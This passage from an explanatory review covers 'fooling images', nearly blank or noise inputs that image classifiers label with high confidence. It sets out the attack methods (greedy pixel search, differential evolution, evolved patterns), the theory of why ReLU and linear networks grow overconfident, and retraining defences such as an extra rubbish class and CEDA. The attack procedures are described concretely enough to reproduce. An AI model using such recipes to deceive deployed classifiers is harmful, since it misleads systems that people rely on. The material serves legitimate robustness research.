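*SPOOF*, which Gupta, Adami and Dolson published in December 2025, replaces evolution with something simpler. The name stands for "Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling". The method has no archive and no pattern network. It starts with a black image $x$ of 224 by 224 pixels and a target class $c$. At each step it picks one pixel and one of the three colour channels at random and replaces that value with a random number between 0 and 1. If $f_c$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class and $x'$ is the altered image, the rule is

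$$x \leftarrow x' \quad \text{if } f_c(x') > f_c(x)$$

Otherwise the change is discarded. Programmers call this greedy hill climbing, because the search accepts any step up and never takes a step down. Gupta, Adami and Dolson allowed 50,000 steps per image and ran all 1,000 ImageNet classes in parallel. These were the results:

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Target classes fooled | Pixels changed (median) |
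|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 1.25% is about 627 pixels, and the rest are black. The figure is about 1,180 pixels for AlexNet and about 1,820 for ViT-B/16.

Each of these pixels needs to have only a small effect. Suppose the classifier initially gives the black image a 0.1% probability of being in the target class. The odds are then 1 to 999, and at 98% they are 49 to 1, an increase by a factor of about 49,000. If all 627 accepted changes multiplied the odds equally, each would raise them by only 1.7%. A person would see no difference from one step to the next.

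The mean confidence is well below the median for the two convolutional networks. On AlexNet, half of the classes reached about 97% or more, but the mean was 75%, so the other half must have averaged only a little over 50%. An attacker who wants a particular class could therefore get an image with low confidence. On ViT-B/16 almost every class was easy, and the median passed 95% after only 13,700 steps.

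A black starting canvas worked best. A white one worked nearly as well but took somewhat longer, and random noise worked worst. When the search started from noise, ResNet-50 was the hardest model to fool and ViT-B/16 the easiest. On MNIST, where the images are much smaller, the greedy search reached 99.68% against LeNet within 500 queries, changing 21% of the canvas, or about 165 pixels.

### A larger budget for the old methods

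Gupta, Adami and Dolson ran the missing longer search in the same paper. They rebuilt both of Nguyen's methods and ran them first with the original budgets, then with one as large as their own. They measure the budget in queries per class, which is the total number of images tested divided by the number of classes. For example, Nguyen's direct encoding tested 400 new images in each of 20,000 generations, for a total of 8 million images, or 8,000 per class. The table gives the median confidence for each method.

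| Search method | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern network | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Pattern network | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Greedy pixel search | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the original budgets, the AlexNet results were close to Nguyen's 88.11% for the pattern network and 21.59% for direct encoding. With about six times as many queries, direct encoding rose from 25.89% to 99.91% and overtook the pattern network. The earlier conclusion that direct encoding mostly fails on ImageNet therefore applies only to a budget of 8,000 queries. Patterns made the search faster, reaching 90% with a quarter of the queries that direct encoding took to reach 26%, but with enough queries the search also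 finds static that AlexNet labels with as much confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues were right on this point, even for ImageNet.

The longer runs also tested 1,000 new images per generation instead of 400. This difference could matter a good deal, because mutations nearly stop after 15,000 generations under Nguyen's schedule, so further generations would add little. That schedule, rather than direct encoding itself, may explain part of the original failure.

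The outcome also depended on the network. With the original budget, ViT-B/16 gave directly encoded static a median confidence of 95.08%, well above what it gave the pattern-network images. If Nguyen's group had been able to start with a vision transformer, they would probably have reported that static works better than patterns.

The greedy search has the highest median on two of the three networks, but direct encoding was stronger on AlexNet, with a mean of 93.76% compared with 75.42%. The greedy search's main advantages are speed and simplicity. It produced all 1,000 AlexNet images in 12 minutes on Nvidia H200 processors, compared with almost two hours for direct encoding and 74 hours for pattern networks on the same budget.

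Gupta, Adami and Dolson used the standard copies of ResNet-50 (2015) and ViT-B/16 (2020) from torchvision, a public software library. They describe ViT-B/16 as arguably the current state of the art. Both networks are still widely used, but they are far from the strongest vision models of 2026.

### Five pixels, or one

A few hundred pixels can still suggest a texture. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) asked how little an image could contain and still fool a classifier. They objected that earlier fooling images kept traces of their classes, such as baseball stitching or a pattern like an armadillo's shell, so a network might be responding to those traces. Their sparse fooling images are a single colour except for a handful of altered pixels, often five.

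With so few pixels, their positions and colours have to be right, and Kumano and colleagues chose them by differential evolution. The method keeps 500 candidate solutions, each of which is a list of positions and colours. To make a new candidate, it takes three existing ones at random and computes

$$v = x_{1} + 0.5\,(x_{2} - x_{3})$$

If the second candidate has a dot in column 10 and the third has one in column 16, the new candidate's dot is placed three columns to the left of the first candidate's. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores higher for the target class. Repeating this for 3,000 rounds takes 1.5 million queries per image, 30 times as many as the greedy search.

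On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have only 1,024 pixels, this worked very well on some canvases. Changing five pixels of a black image raised the confidence of VGG16, a convolutional network, to an average of 99% for each of the ten classes. One pixel was often enough, raising the confidence in "bird" from 0% on plain black to an average of 99%, and in "truck" from 0% to 94%. Some canvases needed no changes. VGG16 labelled a plain red image as a plane with 97% confidence, and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 did the same for plain green with 99%.

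Other combinations failed. Even when altering up to 125 pixels, the search found no blue image that VGG16 scored above 0% for "car". Kumano and colleagues then tried a second method, which uses gradients to match the network's internal response to a real photograph. This method produced blue images that VGG16 labelled as cars, although it altered more than five pixels. The first search had therefore missed fooling images that existed, as had the shorter runs with direct encoding.

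For very simple classifiers, Kumano and colleagues proved when such images exist. Take a classifier with two classes and one layer of weights, a black canvas, and brightness values from 0 to 1. Let $d_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ for the target class minus its weight for the other class. Altering $k$ pixels can reach confidence $M$ exactly when

$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \le \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest positive } d_i$$

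For 90% confidence, the left side is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Five pixels are enough if their weight differences average 0.44. The attacker can choose the five most favourable pixels in the image, so only a few weights need to be large. Deep networks have no such formula, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

On ImageNet, almost all the five-pixel images failed to fool ResNet-50. Five pixels are about 0.01% of an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and each search ran for only 500 rounds to limit computation. A much longer search of 30 million queries produced a grey image with ten altered pixels that the network classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. This is only one success, but it shows that the 627 pixels of the greedy search are not the minimum. The dog and cat classes were again among the hardest. Kumano and colleagues attribute this to competition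 between breeds under softmax, which was also one of Nguyen's explanations.

They traced part of the weakness to max pooling, an operation that keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact position. A network that detects which features are present but not how they fit together might confidently label a few scattered dots. To test this, they compared small MNIST networks with and without max pooling. On grey and white canvases, the best five-pixel images usually reached about 100% confidence with max pooling and close to 0% without it. On a black canvas, however, both networks gave at least 99% to images for all ten digits. A third design, the capsule network, never went above 21%, but its average confidence in real digits was only 20%, so the low figure doesn't show much resistance to fooling. Max pooling can't be the whole explanation, since ViT-B/16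 has none and was the easiest network for the greedy search to fool.

Some of these nearly empty images also fooled a second classifier. Of 672 five-pixel images that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 labelled with at least 90% confidence, VGG16 gave 309 (46%) the same label with at least 90% confidence. Of the five-pixel images that VGG16 labelled this confidently, ResNet-50 did the same for only about 9%.

### A test where the right answer is known

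With images, somebody has to judge whether the result is meaningless. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, avoided this problem by running the greedy search on computer programs. In a simulated world called Avida, a program is a string of instructions, and a few programs can copy themselves. An earlier search tested all 5.4 trillion programs of nine instructions and found 36,171 that can, so anyone can look up whether a given one does.

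Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network to recognise replicators, which are programs that copy themselves. On a test set with equal numbers of replicators and random non-replicators, it was 99.97% accurate. They then started from random or uniform strings of nine instructions, changed one instruction at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence. After 150 queries, the average confidence over 1,560 runs was 100% to four decimal places, but none of the resulting programs could replicate. Most matched the nearest real replicator in five or six instructions.

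Such false positives are common despite the network's high accuracy. It made 2 mistakes on 3,618 non-replicators, or about 0.055%. At that rate, it would mislabel about 3 billion of the 5.4 trillion programs as replicators, more than 80,000 for every real one. Two mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, but even if the true rate is ten times lower, a search guided by confidence will almost always end at a false replicator. Gupta and Adami found the same weakness in several other kinds of classifier, though random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted slightly better. Programs of nine instructions are far simpler than photographs, but the experiment rules out the possibility that the classifier had noticed something real that people overlook.

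### Newer networks

The ImageNet results above cover networks from 2012 to 2020. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same greedy search on newer ones, including DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025. DINOv3 learned from unlabeled images and turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. It has no list of classes, so the researchers represented each ImageNet class by the average embedding of 50 photographs from that class. The search started from a white canvas and changed it to bring its embedding as close as possible to the target class's average.

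After 50,000 queries, 85.8% of the images were closer to their target than to any of the other 999 class averages. The search had changed 0.61% of the colour values, or about 920 out of 150,528. The similarity measure doesn't use softmax, yet the median similarity to the target was 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.61 for real photographs of the class.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues also made images with the same number of altered values in random places. These matched their targets 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The starting image mattered even more than it had for the ImageNet classifiers. The search succeeded 69.4% of the time from a black image and 0.1% of the time from random noise, where it found hardly any single change that helped.

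Larger models seemed somewhat harder to fool. The success rate was 96.5% for the smallest of three DINOv3 models, 85.8% for the middle one and 72.5% for the largest. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and a larger budget could close the gap, as it did for direct encoding.

These images are fragile. CLIP put only 0.2% of those made against DINOv3 in the same class, compared with the roughly 20% that Nguyen and colleagues found between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In a test on 64 DINOv3 images, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 82.8% to zero, and cropping to the central 90% of the picture cut it to 4.7%. Nguyen's evolved images had to survive some cropping because their scores were averaged over ten crops. An attacker could similarly compress each candidate before scoring it, though this would probably take more queries. Even without that step, 50,000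 queries for one image would be hard to send to someone else's system unnoticed.

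## Why classifiers are confident about inputs far from their training data

Searches that use gradients, evolution or random changes to single pixels all find fooling images, so the explanation must lie mainly in the classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the problem to the way classifiers add up many small contributions from across the input.

### Small changes that add up

A classifier with one layer of weights scores a class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, which is written $w^\top x$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the image, the score becomes

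$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it, as in FGSM, so each pixel adds $\epsilon$ times the size of its weight. With $n$ pixel values and an average weight size of $m$, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$.

Let $\epsilon$ and $m$ both be 0.01. The score of a 28 by 28 grey picture, which has 784 values, can then rise by 0.08, while the score of a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, can rise by 15. If two classes started with equal scores, a lead of 15 would put the odds at about 3 million to one. Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of this growth. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, changes with random signs would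 typically move the colour picture's score by about 0.04, nearly 400 times less than the aligned changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close to linear because linear parts are easy to train. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In the group's test with the handwritten 4, the logits rose and fell in nearly straight lines as the change to the image grew.

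A linear score also keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. Goodfellow's group fed their MNIST classifiers noise with a typical length of 28 (the square root of 784), about three times that of an ordinary MNIST digit. Some of the classifiers' confidence may therefore have come from the length of the input.

The linear explanation can also account for different networks making the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits to fool a deep maxout network and then tested softmax regression on them. When both classifiers were wrong, they assigned the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When a radial-basis network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data all resemble one linear classifier.

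Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out a weakness in this explanation. If networks were linear, one gradient step would work as well as many, but attacks that recompute the gradient after each step work better. Linearity may explain why the score rises so easily, but the network's curvature also matters.

### Why scaling an input drives confidence to 100%

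For ReLU networks, part of this argument can be made exact. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some class. If $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ for which

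$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with average or max pooling.

The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. In any region of input space where none of them switches, the network is a single linear map plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ has one row for each class. A network has finitely many units, so it divides the input space into finitely many of these regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it never returns.

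Multiplying $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there for good. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$. Its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*})^\top x \, + \, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

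Every number that multiplies $\alpha$ here is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's map $V$ contain two identical rows. If the rows for cat and dog were identical, their logits would rise at the same rate and neither could outgrow the other. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network with identical rows. They also know of no way to enforce this during training, so identical rows can't serve as a defence for now. "Almost every input" excludes the rare directions in which two different rows make their logits rise at the same rate.

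For example, suppose an input is already in its final region, the constants are zero, and the logits are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 times $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the first class gets 39.8%, slightly more than the one-third it would get by chance. At 10 it gets 72.7%, and at 50 it gets 99.3%. Scaling from 1 to 50 increases the first class's lead over the second from 0.1 to 5 without adding any evidence about what the picture shows.

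A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Hein and colleagues note that this can't solve the problem. With a temperature of 10, the first class in the example would still reach 99.3%, but at a scale of 500 instead of 50.

### Inside the range of real pixels

Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images. The evidence there comes from experiments.

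Hein and colleagues trained a LeNet on MNIST and ResNets on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100. They first tested the networks on smoothed noise that stayed within the valid pixel range. They then took uniform random noise, multiplied each image by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, and clipped the result to the valid range.

| Dataset | Mean confidence on smoothed noise | Median factor needed for 99.9% | Clipped images with over 95% confidence |
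|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Clipping therefore removed very little of the confidence, but it changed the images a lot. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets every value above 0.12 to the maximum, so about 88% of the values in a typical CIFAR-10 image are at full brightness. Such an image is mostly white with darker specks, much like the images the greedy pixel search makes from a white canvas. The result is good evidence about this kind of image, but weaker evidence about noise in general.

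A second test started from the smoothed noise and used gradient steps to change each pixel by at most 0.3. The mean confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets. An attacker who can choose the direction of the change therefore does not need extreme brightness to produce high confidence.

Scaling up the input eventually produced high confidence even in networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to give noise low confidence, as the theorem predicts. On MNIST, however, the median scaling factor needed was $3 \times 10^{15}$.

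### Other activation functions and newer theory

Training shapes a network's output only where there is data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues illustrated this in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) by fitting ReLU networks with 12 hidden units to the curve $x^2$. The output of such a network consists of straight segments joined at bends. When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better positions. Beyond the last bend, the output continues in a straight line regardless of how the true curve behaves.

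Many current networks use a smooth function such as GELU instead of ReLU, and the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. But they were studying how networks extend numerical curves and did not measure classifier confidence.

Vision transformers are outside the theorem for another reason. Networks such as ViT-B/16 rescale their internal signal to a roughly fixed size before the last layer, so their logits stay bounded however large the input. Yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three ImageNet networks to fool with the greedy pixel search, so unlimited growth of the logits can't be the whole explanation for fooling images.

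*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) offers a theory specifically for fooling images, but it studies a chain of matrices with no ReLUs, softmax or class scores, which is very different from a classifier. Lai and Jin build each layer by generating many random rows of weights and keeping those that respond most strongly to one chosen input. The layers therefore amplify whatever another input has in common with the chosen one. After enough layers, almost every input points in the same direction as the chosen one or exactly opposite to it.

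Lai and Jin make their "fooling example" by subtracting a vector of length 10,000, produced by the network, from an MNIST digit, which makes the digit look like noise. They recover the digit by adding back a vector of the same length that the network produced from a different input. The two vectors are almost identical, so they cancel out. Lai and Jin call this shortcut between distant points a wormhole.

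The collapse may carry over to real networks, since a deep chain of layers can send very different inputs to nearly the same output. The recovery does not carry over, because a fooling image built from static has no hidden digit to recover, whereas Lai and Jin's noise contains a complete digit disguised in a known way. The theory also doesn't predict when a trained classifier will be confident, because the network it studies has no confidence score. Lai and Jin acknowledge that extending their results to convolutional networks and transformers remains difficult.

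### Networks that lose confidence with distance

Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way to ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues analysed a version that compares an input $x$ with every training image $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_{kl}$ sets how much training image $l$ counts for class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly that image's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training images, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax divides the confidence almost evenly among the $K$ classes.

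Hein and colleagues also proved how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training image, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class gets a confidence within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every confidence lies between 9% and 11% once $r$ reaches 2.64. Making $A$ 100 times larger raises that distance only to 3.40, so even a network with large weights can't keep its confidence high at large distances.

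This fits the noise test by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a radial-basis network made no mistakes. The network still misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

These networks generalise poorly, however. Moving a handwritten 7 a few pixels to the side can take it far from every stored 7, although a person would hardly notice. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, which helps it recognise new examples but also makes it respond to noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of both by building deeper networks from radial-basis and similar units, but every model that resisted perturbations had a high error rate even on its training data. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a comparable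 guarantee.

One partial solution keeps the ReLU layers and changes only what comes after them. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond, relies on a theorem from an earlier model, NatPN. The ReLU layers turn the input into a list of features, and a probability density measures how common those features are. As the input moves outwards, it again ends up in one linear region, where the features normally grow without limit. The density then falls to zero, and so does the model's evidence for any answer. This guarantee again applies only to inputs infinitely far away, so it doesn't cover the range of real pixel values.

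### More space than the data need

Nguyen and colleagues favoured the explanation that ordinary classifiers are discriminative models, which learn only the boundaries between classes. The region of possible images assigned to a class can therefore be far larger than the region that real pictures of that class occupy, and fooling images can lie in the extra space.

Salvatore and colleagues tested a version of this idea within the range of valid pixels. For each CIFAR-10 class, they collected images that a network labelled with more than 90% confidence. They started from uniform noise, followed the gradient, and stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the images varied in, using the participation ratio:

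$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction $j$. If the images vary in only one direction, $d$ is 1, and if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions, $d$ is 3,072. A standard network had a $d$ of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, $d$ was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

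The measurement doesn't establish Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that each class fills nearly all of image space. A cube with sides half as long as those of image space extends in all 3,072 directions, yet has only $1/2^{3072}$ of the volume. Ten classes also can't each fill most of the space, because no image can belong to two of them with more than 90% confidence in each. The result also partly reflects where the search started, since uniform noise would itself score close to 3,072.

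The experiment does show that almost any noise image is close to one the classifier confidently labels "cat" and another it confidently labels "truck". This fits the earlier CIFAR-10 test, in which the classifier never labeled plain noise an airplane but sometimes did after a single gradient step changed the image. A class can take up a tiny share of the input space and still be near almost every point in it.

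In a simplified model, a class occupies a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is at least $(D - d)/6$. For CIFAR-10, this lower bound is 2 when $d$ is 3,060 and 510 when $d$ is 10. The average squared distance between two random images is 512, so a ten-dimensional class is about as far from a random image as another random image is.

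Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks that better resisted perturbation attacks had lower-dimensional classes, and the search had to move further from noise to reach them. In the most resistant networks, $d$ was still about 250. A few of their lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but most images still looked like noise. This correlation doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, because training against perturbations could cause both.

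### Could a model of the data flag the noise?

A generative model learns how likely an image is, and sometimes also which label it should have. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that such a model would assign fooling images a low probability, which could be used to discount the classifier's confidence. They could not test this because generative models in 2014 could not yet handle ImageNet.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, on MNIST. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits but 97.5% on perturbed ones, so being generative did not prevent it from mislabeling them. They did not report whether the model also assigned low probability to the perturbed digits, as Nguyen's proposal requires.

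In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood each assigned to SVHN's pictures of house numbers. All three gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training images.

Likelihood is measured here in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. For Glow, a model that computes likelihoods exactly, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Images of a single flat colour scored lowest, at 0.589. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

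Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to differences in contrast. House numbers have roughly the same average brightness as CIFAR-10 pictures, but their pixel values vary less, with a variance 11% to 21% lower depending on the colour channel. If likelihood is highest near the average image and falls off in every direction, less varied images receive higher likelihoods. Making the pictures greyer raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. The explanation is an approximation, and the full derivation applies only to a restricted version of Glow.

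If the explanation is right, whether a generative model flags a fooling image depends on which kind the attacker uses. The model may well flag uniform static, because it varies more than photographs do. It would probably accept the black or white canvases with a few altered pixels, because they are close to a flat colour, the kind of image with the highest likelihood.

Defenders of generative models have replied in two ways. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the failures to imperfect models. It argues that a good approximation of the true distribution would give unfamiliar data a low likelihood, but that a higher score on the training data doesn't guarantee a good approximation. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, instead test whether an image's likelihood is typical of the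 training data, so a likelihood that is too high also counts as suspicious.

A biased coin shows why this makes sense. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick, because typical sequences have about 600 heads. Even a perfect model of the coin gives the all-heads sequence the highest probability, which weakens the first reply. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise associates the failures particularly with unfamiliar data that are "simpler" than the training set.

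The typicality test detected the unfamiliar datasets in several of the difficult cases from 2018, but those datasets were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the test could search for an image that has a typical likelihood and also fools the classifier.

### Real features without the object

A competing explanation is that the classifier responds to patterns that distinguish the class in photographs, but the fooling image contains too few of them for a person to see the object. The red stitching in Nguyen's baseball image is a well-known example.

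Nguyen and colleagues found further support in the variety of their images. Evolution produced very different images for different classes, which suggests that it was finding patterns specific to each. It could have produced almost the same image for every class, with invisible differences, since tiny changes can switch a photograph's label.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* that CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed confident on real photographs even when 95% of an image was masked and people could make out nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. They call this overinterpretation, meaning that the classifier finds strong evidence for a class in patterns that look like nonsense to people. These patterns alone were enough to reach high accuracy on test images, so they are information that the dataset really contains rather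 than accidents of one network.

This helps explain why a classifier can be confident about a nearly blank image. But the pixels that Carter's group kept came unaltered from photographs of the class, while a fooling image may have started as static. Their work shows that fragments of a photograph can be enough for a confident label, but it doesn't show that every fooling image contains such fragments.

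Testing an image on other networks is a rough way to check whether it contains real features, since networks trained on similar photographs should recognise the same ones. Nguyen's pattern images carried over between AlexNet and GoogLeNet far more often than chance, while the nearly blank images made against DINOv3 hardly ever carried over to CLIP. Real features probably explain much of the first result and very little of the second. However, agreement between networks doesn't prove that an image contains real features, because networks would also respond alike if, as Goodfellow suggested, they all learn something close to the same linear classifier.

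Salvatore and colleagues found that the whole region belonging to each class had a lower dimension in robust networks. They raise this as another objection to explanations based on features, because if networks were fooled only by relying on certain patterns that people can't perceive, a robust network would just need to ignore those patterns. The finding doesn't rule out real features, since ignoring many weak patterns at once could also lower the dimension.

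Both accounts can be true of the same image. A stitch-like pattern may raise the score for "baseball" because real baseballs have stitches, and repeating the pattern may keep raising the score because the network adds up the evidence whether or not the image shows a ball.

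## Training classifiers to reject noise

Classifiers are not ordinarily trained to handle meaningless input, so an obvious remedy is to include such input in the training. How well this works depends heavily on the noise used in the test. Noise from the same source as the training noise is the easiest to reject. New kinds of noise are harder, and noise that an attacker has optimised against the retrained classifier is harder still.

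### An extra class for rubbish

Nguyen and colleagues evolved pattern-network images to fool a classifier, added them to the training data as a new class, and trained a new classifier. They then ran evolution again to test whether it could produce images that fooled the new classifier.

On MNIST, evolution could still fool networks that had been retrained on fooling images. The first round of retraining added 6,000 fooling images to the training set and each later round added 1,000, which produced 14 retrained networks in addition to the original. Evolution reached a median confidence of at least 97% against 12 of the 14. The median was only 72.5% against the fourth network and 76.1% against the seventh, but each time it was back above 97% against the next network, so the resistance didn't build up. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the error rate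 on ordinary digits had stayed close to 1%.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the median confidence on fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round of retraining with a new class for such images. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The new class contained 9,000 images, about seven times as many as a typical ImageNet class. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

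Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pattern-network images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits. A digit is a few pale strokes on a dark background, and pattern networks readily produce strokes and bars. To see what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable images that Picbreeder users had bred. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on images like them.

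The network had therefore learned to recognise a drawing style, which fits their explanation but weakens the result as a defence. It rejected pictures that people can recognise, and the second attack still used only the style it had learned to reject. An attacker could switch to static or to a black canvas with a few bright pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues had the same difficulty, since noise altered by a single gradient sign step could still fool the maxout network they had trained to reject noise. They don't report how often this worked. The training didn't reduce the network's accuracy on digits or noticeably improve it, whereas training on perturbed digits had cut its error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%.

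More recently, Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the extra-class experiment on three ImageNet networks in *SPOOF*. They added 10,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data), and attacked the networks again. The table gives the median confidence before and after this training.

| Network | Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
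| AlexNet | Pattern network | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct encoding | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | Greedy pixel search | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | Pattern network | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct encoding | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | Greedy pixel search | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | Pattern network | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct encoding | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | Greedy pixel search | 99.61% | 99.99% |

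Retraining worked well only against direct encoding on ResNet-50, and that attack still fooled the network for 35% of the target classes. The greedy search had 150,000 queries per image after retraining, up from 50,000, because confidence was still rising at the original limit. Its higher figures therefore don't show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. On ResNet-50, it also had to change more pixels after retraining, about 870 instead of 630.

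The experiment retrained only the last layer, which limits what it can show. The earlier layers turn each picture into a list of features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those features for each class. If a fooling image produces nearly the same features as a real photograph of a starfish, no choice of weights can reject one and accept the other. Retraining all the layers could change the features. When Nguyen's group trained a whole new AlexNet with a similar number of fooling images, the pattern-network attack fell to 11.7%, compared with 83.97% when only the last layer was retrained. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the possible benefit comes from retraining the earlier layers.

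### Low confidence on noise and around it

A classifier can also learn to reject noise without an extra class, by spreading its confidence evenly over the classes it already has. Hein and colleagues called their version of this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y_i, f(x_i)) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{l}\, \log p_l(Z)\Big]$$

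The first term is the usual loss on $N$ labelled pictures. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image, $p_l(Z)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $l$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the noise term counts. With ten classes, the second term is 0 when the network is certain and reaches its minimum, about −2.3, when every class gets 10%. Half the images in each training batch were noise.

CEDA lowers the confidence at the noise images themselves, but an attacker can start from one and move to a nearby point that the training never visited. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore replaces each noise image with the worst image near it:

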